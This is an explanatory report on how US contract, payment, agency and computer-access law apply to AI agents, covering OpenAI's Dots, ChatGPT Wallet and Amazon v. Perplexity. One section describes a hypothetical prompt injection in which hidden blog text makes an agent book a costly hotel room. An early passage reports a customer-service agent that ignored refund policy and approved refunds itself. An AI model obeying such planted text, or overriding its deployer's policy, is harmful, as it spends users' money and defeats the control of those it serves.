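# AI agents and US law: who is responsible when software acts without step-by-step approval

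## How does an AI agent differ from a chat assistant in the eyes of the law?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions toward a goal with some independence. It may buy goods, send messages, run code or access other computers, often without anyone approving each step. A chat assistant answers in text, images or speech and leaves any action to the user. The law firm Baker McKenzie uses the definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, which describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy".

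The United States has no general statute on AI agents, so courts and agencies apply rules written for people, products and simpler software. They first have to settle attribution, which means deciding whether the law treats something the software did as the action of a particular person or company.

OpenAI's Dots are a current consumer example. On December 2, 2026, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app. A user can ask a Dot once to watch an internet bill, and it will flag a later price rise and look for a better deal without a new request. With permission, it fills in saved website passwords. In the US it can also pay at checkout, but the user must approve every purchase. OpenAI's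 *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot detects the drop, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

The store may also have an AI agent to receive that request. Amazon's cloud business has launched AI agents for customer service departments that handle refunds themselves, according to the title of PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Such software can make expensive mistakes. Digital Today relays an IBM executive's account of a customer-service AI agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own.

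Both products hold credentials, operate other software, move money, change records and keep working without new instructions. A single product can also be both a chat assistant and an agent. For example, ChatGPT can answer a question one minute and send an email the next. A dispute therefore depends on what the software did on that occasion, regardless of what its maker calls it.

### From content to conduct

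Lawsuits over chat assistants are mostly about content. The plaintiff claims that an answer was false or defamatory, or that it copied a protected work. The company may respond with free-speech arguments or with Section 230, a provision of federal communications law that protects online services from liability for material that somebody else created. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, describes *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a case from before chat assistants in which a website operator edited and posted an email accusing a woman of possessing looted paintings. The majority held that Section 230 protected him if he reasonably understood that the sender meant the message for publication.

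Chat assistants fit that provision awkwardly, because the model composes the text itself. Plaintiffs also try to frame their claims to avoid it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cites the Florida attorney general's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that ChatGPT is an addictive and unreliable product that lacks meaningful safeguards.

The legal questions about an AI agent often concern its actions rather than its words. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates the change with a school holiday, for which earlier generative AI gives a parent a detailed itinerary, while an AI agent books the day camps and zoo trips. A parent with an itinerary decides before anything is booked, and a court can examine that decision, but a parent using an agent may learn of the bookings after the money has been spent. Section 230 would be hard to apply to a mistaken booking because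 the booking doesn't publish anyone's words, so other bodies of law come into play.

| What the AI agent does | Body of law | What the parties argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a television | Contract | Whether the order binds the user |
| Logs in to a store with the user's password | Computer access, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking | Whether the user's permission is enough, or the store must agree too |
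| Pays with a stored card | Payments | Whether the cardholder authorized the charge |
| Deletes a stranger's files | Tort, the law of civil wrongs | Whether someone failed to take care, or supplied a defective product |

These rules apply in addition to the rules on content, as Baker McKenzie notes. For example, an AI agent that writes and posts advertisements can defame a competitor and breach a platform's access rules with the same post.

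### What a person approved, and what record remains

ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service that Dots use, requires the user to approve each step. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, and the payment network issues a token that stands in for the real card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check on every purchase as a selling point. Each approval also has legal value, because it creates a record that ties particular goods and a price to one person's decision. If the user buys a television, however, the record does not show why the AI agent suggested that model or which cheaper ones it passed over.

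Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually hand purchases to the AI agent entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods. Approving a plan or budget in advance leaves a record of the limits and a list of what the agent bought. If the agent makes a $900 purchase against a $500 limit, the case is easy. It is harder if the agent buys forty boxes of detergent within a $500 household budget, because the user approved the budget but never thought about detergent.

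Different companies may also hold the two halves of that record. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Panelists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Standing permission goes further and lets the AI agent act until someone withdraws that permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for connected apps. ChatGPT can always ask first; read freely but ask before changing anything; carry out low-risk actions alone; or perform every supported action with no further prompt. OpenAI warns that the last setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Some approval prompts also let the user choose between allowing one action and always allowing such actions.

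A setting is weak evidence because it shows only that someone once chose it and contains nothing about the email or deletion in dispute. Lawyers must therefore argue about what that person could reasonably have expected. The low-risk setting complicates this further because the user picks the category, but OpenAI's systems decide which actions fall into it.

In a business, it may be hard to find out who chose to let an AI agent act without approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions which change data require human approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can configure this differently. A clerk who supervises an AI agent that issues refunds may be relying on a choice a colleague made months before. To trace that choice, the company needs an audit log, which records what the agent did, on whose instruction and with which permissions.

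### Who may be liable, and on what basis

The developer is the company that builds the underlying model or the agent product. The deployer, which some bills call the "operator", uses the AI agent in its own operations or offers it to customers. The user gives the AI agent its task, and a third party is anyone else affected by what the agent does. If a retailer runs a refund agent bought from a software company, the software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. A shopper who asks the agent for a refund is the user. Another customer, whose account the agent debits by mistake, is a third party.

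One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by building Dots and offering them to the public. How to divide responsibility among the roles is unsettled. Desai and Riedl treat whether the developer or the user should be responsible as an open question, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a business chose its vendor, tested the AI agent, monitored it and responded to incidents. The firm adds that the standard will probably change, so light supervision that seems reasonable today may count as careless once better practice is common. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its best-known use is against sellers of defective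 products. That law developed around physical goods, so how far it applies to software is disputed.

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. In the standard case, an employer must pay for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*).

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

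Under US agency law, the rules on when one person acts for another, an AI agent does not have the legal position of an employee. A legal agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control, and both must consent to the arrangement. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American Law Institute's summary of these rules, and courts often follow it. Under section 1.04, comment e, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it.

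DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a program is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. For this purpose, she classes it with a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

One consequence is that the AI agent cannot be liable itself, so any liability has to fall on a person or a company. Another is that a retailer could not defend itself by saying that its refund agent had gone on what lawyers call a frolic. An employer escapes vicarious liability when an employee goes off on his own business and injures someone. DeMott rejects the comparison for software, arguing that if a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user as it would if any other tool had broken down.

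The same rule also removes one way for injured people to recover damages. An employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness even when the employer did nothing wrong. But a tool can't be careless, so the victim must show that the company itself was careless or find another ground, such as a defective product.

Companies, unlike programs, can be legal agents. A firm that runs an AI agent for a user might qualify if it agreed to act on the user's behalf and under the user's control. Payment alone does not create an agency relationship. In *Batzel*, the website's sponsor had paid the operator $8,000 but had no right to control what he published, and all the judges agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable for his post.

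DeMott was writing in the mid-2000s about programs that worked within constraints someone had written into them. Desai and Riedl also class AI agents as tools, because software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear a lawsuit. But they point out that older software agents had a finite set of possible responses, while those built on language models seem to have no discrete limit on the actions they can generate. This makes the typewriter comparison less apt, but the rule that software is legally a tool still stands. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has described an AI agent as a tool, and Baker McKenzie thinks the definition of "electronic agent" in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is broad enough to cover modern systems.

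### Authority

Lawyers still use agency law's terms for authority to measure how much power a person handed over. Actual authority exists when the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. It includes implied authority, because instructions are never complete. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who at 3 p.m. tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant probably has implied authority to pay FedEx $150, even though the Postal Service would have charged $75.

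Because a court cannot easily determine what an AI agent reasonably believed, Frankfurt Kurnit looks at the user's conduct instead. In its view, the user's commands, settings and permission toggles would be evidence of express authority, and a habit of letting the AI agent do a certain kind of task without intervening would be evidence of implied authority.

Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own conduct, that a person may act for the principal. DeMott describes a 2006 case in which a man bought railcars for scrap with a check for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the buyer an email address on its domain. The court held that the address showed some association with the company, but no power to commit it to such a deal.

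An older case, involving Thomas Edison's recording company, went the other way. The company had told its representative to promise singers payment only out of a recital's revenue, but he hired them on the unconditional terms usual in the music business. The court held that the singers had no reason to suspect the limit. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. Under the railcar case's reasoning, a message from such an address would not by itself show that the user had agreed to be bound by whatever the Dot proposed.

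A principal can also approve an act afterwards. Under the doctrine of ratification, someone who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act may be treated as having authorized it. For example, a user whose AI agent buys a television without permission weakens any later complaint by keeping and using it.

### How much force each legal text has

A statute binds everyone within its reach, and courts must apply it unless it conflicts with higher law. One example is California's AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Regulations, which agencies issue under power given to them by a legislature, bind in much the same way. Agency guidance is advice. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners have urged organizations to limit what AI agents can access and to log what the agents do. Ignoring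 that advice is not in itself an offense, but a plaintiff may cite the guidance to show what a careful company would have done.

In March 2026, a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Comet, Perplexity's AI agent, which shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. A preliminary injunction binds the parties temporarily and is based on a judge's estimate of who is likely to win. The order was on hold during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit reversed it in August. Legal commentary from that spring and early summer that relies on the injunction is out of date on that point.

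## When does a contract or payment made by an AI agent bind its user?

When an AI agent buys something, the user may face two separate disputes. Contract law governs a dispute with the seller over whether the user owes the price, while federal payment rules govern a dispute with the bank or card company over money that has already left the account. The tests differ, so whether the user owes the seller does not determine whether the user can get a refund from the bank or card company.

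### E-SIGN and the condition of attribution

Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000 to stop people from escaping contracts merely because they were electronic. Its definition of an "electronic agent", in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers a program "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, wholly or partly without a person's review at the time. An AI agent that reorders printer ink overnight easily meets this definition. The provision matters little when a Dot shows its user a television and the total, then waits for a fingerprint, because the user has personally agreed to the purchase.

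Under the E-SIGN Act, 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract such as the overnight order solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase, and Baker McKenzie reads it as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. State law therefore has to settle whether the software's action is attributable to the user.

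### Whose act was it?

Most of that state law comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the Uniform Law Commission. The states appoint the commission's members, who are lawyers, judges and professors, to draft laws for legislatures to adopt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* counts 49 states that have adopted UETA, and the law firm Proskauer identifies New York as the exception. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and E-SIGN applies there too.

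Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can prove that it was. The official comment says a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which it calls the person's tool. In one of its examples, a business programs a computer to order goods when its inventory data meets certain parameters. The order is attributable to the business, just as it would be if an employee had filled in a paper form.

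A password or face scan helps show whose act it was. But the drafters deliberately gave these security procedures no special legal force, so a user can still try to prove that a hacker placed the order.

Section 14, enacted by the Maine Legislature as *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If a traveler's AI agent and a hotel's booking software agree on a room, neither side can get out of the deal on the ground that no person reviewed it. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

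The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act was written for software that works within preset limits, but its drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports that DeMott still regards AI agents as instruments, however independently they operate.

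That position fits the 1999 comment well, and a court that adopts it will usually hold the user to the deal. The user's best reply is that the computer in the drafters' example ordered within parameters the business had set. An AI agent that spends $1,400 after its user typed "no more than $300" has exceeded the only parameter the user gave it, and a court could decide that the order was not the user's act. The seller would answer that it never saw the limit.

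### Mistakes by the user and mistakes by the AI agent

UETA has a rule for mistakes, but it protects a person dealing with someone else's automated system, not the person the system acts for. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated order page. Under section 10, which Maine enacted as *Effect of change or error*, the shopper can cancel if the page gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must promptly notify the seller, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and have received no benefit from them. Sellers therefore have a reason to add a confirmation screen, and they cannot remove this protection in their terms.

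The right covers only mistakes that people themselves make while using somebody else's electronic agent. A shopper whose own AI agent orders 1,000 boxes does not qualify, because the shopper made no error and the shopper's own software was at fault. A confirmation screen also offers little protection, since the AI agent can click through it without the shopper seeing the quantity.

A user could argue that a hosted product such as a Dot is OpenAI's electronic agent, so that a slip in typing instructions to it counts as an error in dealing with somebody else's software. This argument fits the text poorly, because the section requires the individual to notify the other party and return what that party supplied. Those requirements make sense if the software belongs to the seller, but make very little sense if it belongs to a technology company that did not supply the goods.

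Another rule in Section 10 does cover machine errors. When the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid an erroneous record that the procedure would have caught. For example, a company and its supplier might agree that any order over 500 boxes needs a second message. Few consumers have such an arrangement with a store.

Most AI agent errors therefore fall under the ordinary law of mistake, which gives little help when only one party was mistaken. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, that party can avoid the contract only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and had a material effect, and the party does not bear the risk of it. The party must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had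 reason to know of it. A seller might have reason to know if a household orders 1,000 boxes of detergent, but a hotel that sells one room at its advertised price would not.

### Terms that only the AI agent saw

Booking sites usually ask customers to accept terms, which may include an arbitration clause or a no-refund policy. Courts generally enforce online terms if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer did something that clearly showed agreement. Both tests are based on the assumption that a human is looking at a screen. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers it unsettled whether a consumer has received notice or given informed consent when an AI agent ticks the box.

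The seller has the better argument about ordinary terms. People are routinely bound by contracts they did not read, so someone who sends software to click "I agree" has a weak objection that nobody read the terms. Section 14 also allows for a contract whose terms no individual reviewed. But it leaves the contract's content to general contract law, so a user can still argue that a clause was hidden or unconscionable.

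If the AI agent were a person, agency law would make it easier for the seller to show that the user had notice of the contract terms. A principal is generally treated as knowing what a legal agent learns while working for them, so notice to an assistant counts as notice to the employer. Software cannot be a legal agent, so a court would have to extend that rule by analogy or treat the software's click as the user's own.

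Disclosures that a statute requires in writing are a harder case for the seller. Section 7001(c) of the U.S. Code lets a business deliver these electronically only if the consumer consents in a way that "reasonably demonstrates that the consumer can access information" in the format the business will use. If an AI agent applies for a loan and consents to electronic documents, the borrower could argue that the agent's click showed only that the software could open the file, so the lender never properly delivered the disclosures. The loan contract would probably still be valid, because under E-SIGN a failure to obtain consent in this way does not by itself invalidate a contract.

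These disputes will also raise problems of proof. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which introduces a paper by the association's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman, asks what happens when nobody can explain what an AI agent agreed to, on whose authority and under what terms. A seller can prove what its site displayed if it keeps a record of the page and the click, but a user who wants to contest the terms needs the AI agent's audit log.

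### When the bank must return the money

UETA does not cover the payment itself. Its drafters excluded the main bodies of state payment law because payments involve banks and other parties outside the sale. The important payment rules for consumers are federal.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. Use of a credit card is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit.

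If a payment meets the definition, these limits apply:

| Payment | When the customer reports it | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Debit, after the loss or theft of a card or code | Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Debit, after the loss or theft of a card or code | Later than that | $500 |
| Debit, where an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement | More than 60 days after the bank sent the statement | No limit on later transfers that a timely report would have prevented |
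| Credit | At any time | $50 |

The 60-day rule can be expensive for someone who leaves an AI agent running and ignores their bank statements. If a criminal makes small debits through the agent, the user may have to bear the loss from every debit made after day 60 and before the bank learns of the problem. A credit card customer also has 60 days to dispute a billing error, such as a charge for something the seller never delivered.

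It is doubtful that an AI agent's purchase can meet either definition, because both require that a "person" acted without authority. Under Regulation E, a person is a human being or an organization. If the AI agent is only the user's tool, the user initiated the transfer and no other person was involved. The limits then do not apply, regardless of what the software did wrong.

The user could answer that the company running the AI agent initiated the transfer, and that a company counts as a "person" because it is an organization. But Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer furnished an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of reaching the account. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until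 the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A user who saves a debit card in an AI agent's wallet has arguably furnished it in the same way, and switching off the AI agent's permission in an app would not notify the bank.

Credit card law reaches a similar result through apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate with permission to charge up to $500, and the associate charged more than ten times that. An Alabama appeals court held that this was not unauthorized use, because the cardholder had voluntarily given him the card. A user who gives an AI agent a card and a $500 budget seems to be in much the same position. But the borrower in *Martin* was human, and Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, describes the authority test in Regulation Z as untested for AI agents.

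Banks are uneasy about these rules too. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unknowingly take on the risk of AI agents' mistakes in transactions. It notes that the "errors" banks must correct under Regulation E include an "incorrect" transfer. The term more naturally means that the bank or merchant moved the wrong amount or used the wrong account, which did not happen if the bank paid exactly what the AI agent ordered. But a consumer could argue that a payment for the wrong goods is also incorrect.

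Under both federal statutes, the bank or card company must prove that a disputed payment was authorized. PYMNTS reports that banks are still discussing how to verify what a shopper delegated to an agent. Until they can, some users may win disputes because the bank or card company lacks evidence of authorization.

Businesses have less protection than consumers. Regulation E covers only consumer accounts, and a company's wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another model statute that the states have adopted. If the bank and the company agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the company is usually bound by any payment order that passed the procedure. An order from an AI agent that has the company's credentials will pass. The $50 credit card limit also protects businesses, but a company that gets ten or more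 cards for its employees can agree to give it up.

### The $1,400 hotel room

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine uses the request to "book a good hotel in New York" to show how an AI agent could spend far more than its user expected. Suppose the user has $250 in mind but doesn't say so. The agent has standing permission to pay and books a non-refundable room at a highly rated hotel for $1,400.

The user very probably owes the hotel the money. The user set the AI agent to work, the order counts as the user's act under section 9, and under section 14 it does not matter that nobody reviewed it. Section 10 does not help the user, because the booking record contains no error. It shows the room and price the AI agent selected. The hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake, since people do pay $1,400 for rooms in New York. The instruction was also vague enough that the AI agent arguably followed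 it.

The bank will probably refuse a refund too. If the user paid by debit card, either the user initiated the payment using the agent as a tool, or the agent's provider initiated it with a card the user had furnished. If the user paid by credit card, the user had given the agent authority to pay for a hotel. A billing-error claim fails because the hotel is ready to provide what it sold. Unless the hotel makes an exception, the user either loses $1,400 or stays in a much nicer room than planned. Staying would weaken any later claim that the user received no benefit.

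A stated limit of $300 would help the user, but mainly against the AI agent's provider. The AI agent would have had no actual authority to spend $1,400. The rule about furnished cards would still apply to a debit card user, and a credit card user could still be bound by apparent authority, because the hotel saw valid card details and no limit. If the AI agent had passed the limit on to the hotel's software, the hotel would have had reason to know of the mistake, and the user could ask a court to set the contract aside.

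### The same room, but a malicious page caused the booking

Now suppose the AI agent opens a travel blog while comparing hotels. The page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to book the $1,400 room immediately, and the agent books it. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish a user's instructions from other text they read.

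If the hotel planted the text, the user should not have to pay. Fraud is the obvious ground but an imperfect fit, because fraud in contract law usually requires a false statement that a person relied on, and the hidden text was a command that no person read. The user may do better by arguing that the hotel took control of the user's tool, so that under section 9 the booking was the hotel's act and not the user's.

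The case is harder if a blogger planted the hidden command to earn a referral fee, because the hotel is then as innocent as the user. When an outsider's misrepresentation induces a contract, the Restatement lets the victim cancel unless the other party, in good faith and without reason to know of the deception, has given value or materially relied on the deal. A user who cancels within ten minutes therefore has a good chance of undoing the booking. A user who notices a month later, after the hotel has turned other guests away, probably bears the loss under contract law. This rule applies only if a court accepts that a hidden command counts as a misrepresentation. A court could instead treat the blogger like a hacker and find that the booking was never the user's act.

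The bank dispute depends on who initiated the payment. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The user can argue that the blogger did the equivalent by seizing control of an AI agent that held the card. The exception for furnished cards should not apply, because the user never furnished the blogger with anything. The bank will compare the case to a scam that tricks the victim into sending the money personally, which banks usually treat as an authorized payment. It will add that the order came from the user's own AI agent with the right credentials.

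The user's comparison seems closer, because a scam victim decides to make the payment and this user didn't. But if a court treats the AI agent purely as the user's tool, it could hold that deceiving the tool is the same as deceiving the user. If the user wins, the bank must refund the money and may try to recover it from the hotel under the card network's rules. If the bank wins, the user is left with claims against a blogger who may be impossible to find and an AI provider whose terms may disclaim responsibility.

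The answer is clearer if the hidden text makes the AI agent reveal the card number and a criminal later uses it, because a human other than the cardholder has then used the card without any authority. Both regulations cover this ordinary kind of fraud.

### What regulators, card networks and the law's drafters have done

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for both regulations, could settle much of this with a rule or an official interpretation. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no Bureau rule or guidance on AI agents. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau proposed an interpretive rule on how Regulation E applies to newer digital payments. Payments Dive describes the proposal as an effort to reinforce consumers' rights to dispute errors. The Bureau withdrew it in May 2025. Its spring 2026 agenda includes work on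 Regulation E, but the item listed in Venable's *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change* (2026) concerns prepaid accounts.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, held a symposium on payments made by AI agents and concluded that it is unclear how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies to them. In June 2026, Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the country had legal certainty for payments that go "off the rails" because an AI agent did something unauthorized (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, would not determine who bears the losses from such payments.

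Major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, and lawyers expect litigation over consumer protection law (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*). Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

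Terms like these can have less legal effect than they seem to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers waive their rights under it, so a bank cannot use its terms to make a customer pay for a transfer that the Act treats as unauthorized. In the ordinary hotel case, the customer would probably bear the loss even without such a term. The term matters most in cases like the malicious blog, because a customer who reads the term may decide not to pursue a claim that could have succeeded.

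The card networks have concentrated on identifying AI agents and recording what users allow. Mastercard's Agent Pay program, announced in April 2025, requires AI agents to register before they can pay and gives them tokens in place of card numbers. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an AI agent signs its messages cryptographically so that a store can tell it from a malicious bot. Neither would have prevented the $1,400 booking, because a properly registered AI agent can still choose the wrong hotel.

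A signed record of the user's limits would be more useful. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Mastercard and American Express supported when it launched in September 2025, lets users sign a "mandate" that sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for purchases made in their absence. If the hotel's software received a mandate with a $300 limit and accepted $1,400 anyway, the hotel would struggle to claim that it was misled about the AI agent's authority. The user might also argue that the mandate was an agreed procedure for detecting errors under section 10. If the user asked only for "a good hotel", the mandate would record only that vague request.

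Payment networks and card companies can promise more than the law requires. Many already waive the $50 that Regulation Z lets them charge, and American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. These promises are voluntary, and their terms determine whether they cover an AI agent's poor choices as well as fraud.

The Uniform Law Commission has not started a project to update UETA for AI agents. Its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists new committees on subjects such as deed fraud, pet ownership after divorce and vehicle subscriptions. Its *Study Committees* lists only one committee named for AI, which covers AI use by state governments. Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the acts approved in July, none of which is on electronic transactions.

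The closest project is a joint committee with the American Law Institute that is conducting a fast-track study of who should bear losses from fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The study covers Article 4A, so it could change who bears the loss when someone tricks a business's AI agent into wiring money. It would not help the traveler with the $1,400 room, who paid by card and was not defrauded.

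## Can a website refuse an AI agent that its customer has sent?

Some businesses do not want AI agents on their sites, even when a paying customer sends one. They can try to block the software and can forbid it in their terms of service. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tested whether they can also use the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), against the company that makes the agent. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon probably could not. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had applied the CFAA to an AI agent. The ruling is narrow, and much of it depends on how Perplexity built its product.

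### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A customer who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product. The Assistant then works inside the customer's password-protected account.

Amazon had warned Perplexity before Comet came out that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon's main objection was that the Assistant did not identify itself. Browsers send websites a short identifying label, the user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the Assistant. Amazon therefore could not use the label to tell the Assistant from a human shopper and block it. In its October 31 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon ordered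 Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome.

Amazon had already put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

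On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained.

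Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit case, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Power ran a website that showed a person's social media accounts in one place. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power lacked authorization once it had received the letter. The judges imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out despite the friend's permission. On that reasoning, Amazon's letter ended any right Perplexity had to access Amazon's site, whatever Amazon's customers wanted.

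Chesney's ban never took effect. She paused it for a week so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which put it on hold for the rest of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one appeals judge at the June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law much older than AI agents.

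### What Amazon had to prove

A company that sues under the part of the CFAA Amazon used must prove five things, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorization, or it went beyond the access it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet.
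5. The conduct caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon would probably fail on the first element, access. The court did not need to settle authorization, the main issue in both *Power Ventures* and Chesney's order. Intent did not decide the case either, though it raises its own difficulties when nobody told the AI agent to break in.

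### Who entered Amazon's computers

Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Smith then looked at which computers communicated with each other.

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant for batteries. The browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant presses the button in the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the customer's computer but never with Amazon's.

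Amazon replied that those servers were not passive, because they directed what the Assistant did inside customers' accounts. So the judges also considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. They held that the customer was using the tool. The Assistant itself could not be liable for the access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software. That left the customer as the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

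This is the most debatable step in the opinion. The customer decides to buy batteries on Amazon, but Perplexity's model selects which result to open and which button to press, so arguably both the customer and Perplexity used the Assistant. The court left some room for this view by holding only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not "by themselves" amount to access.

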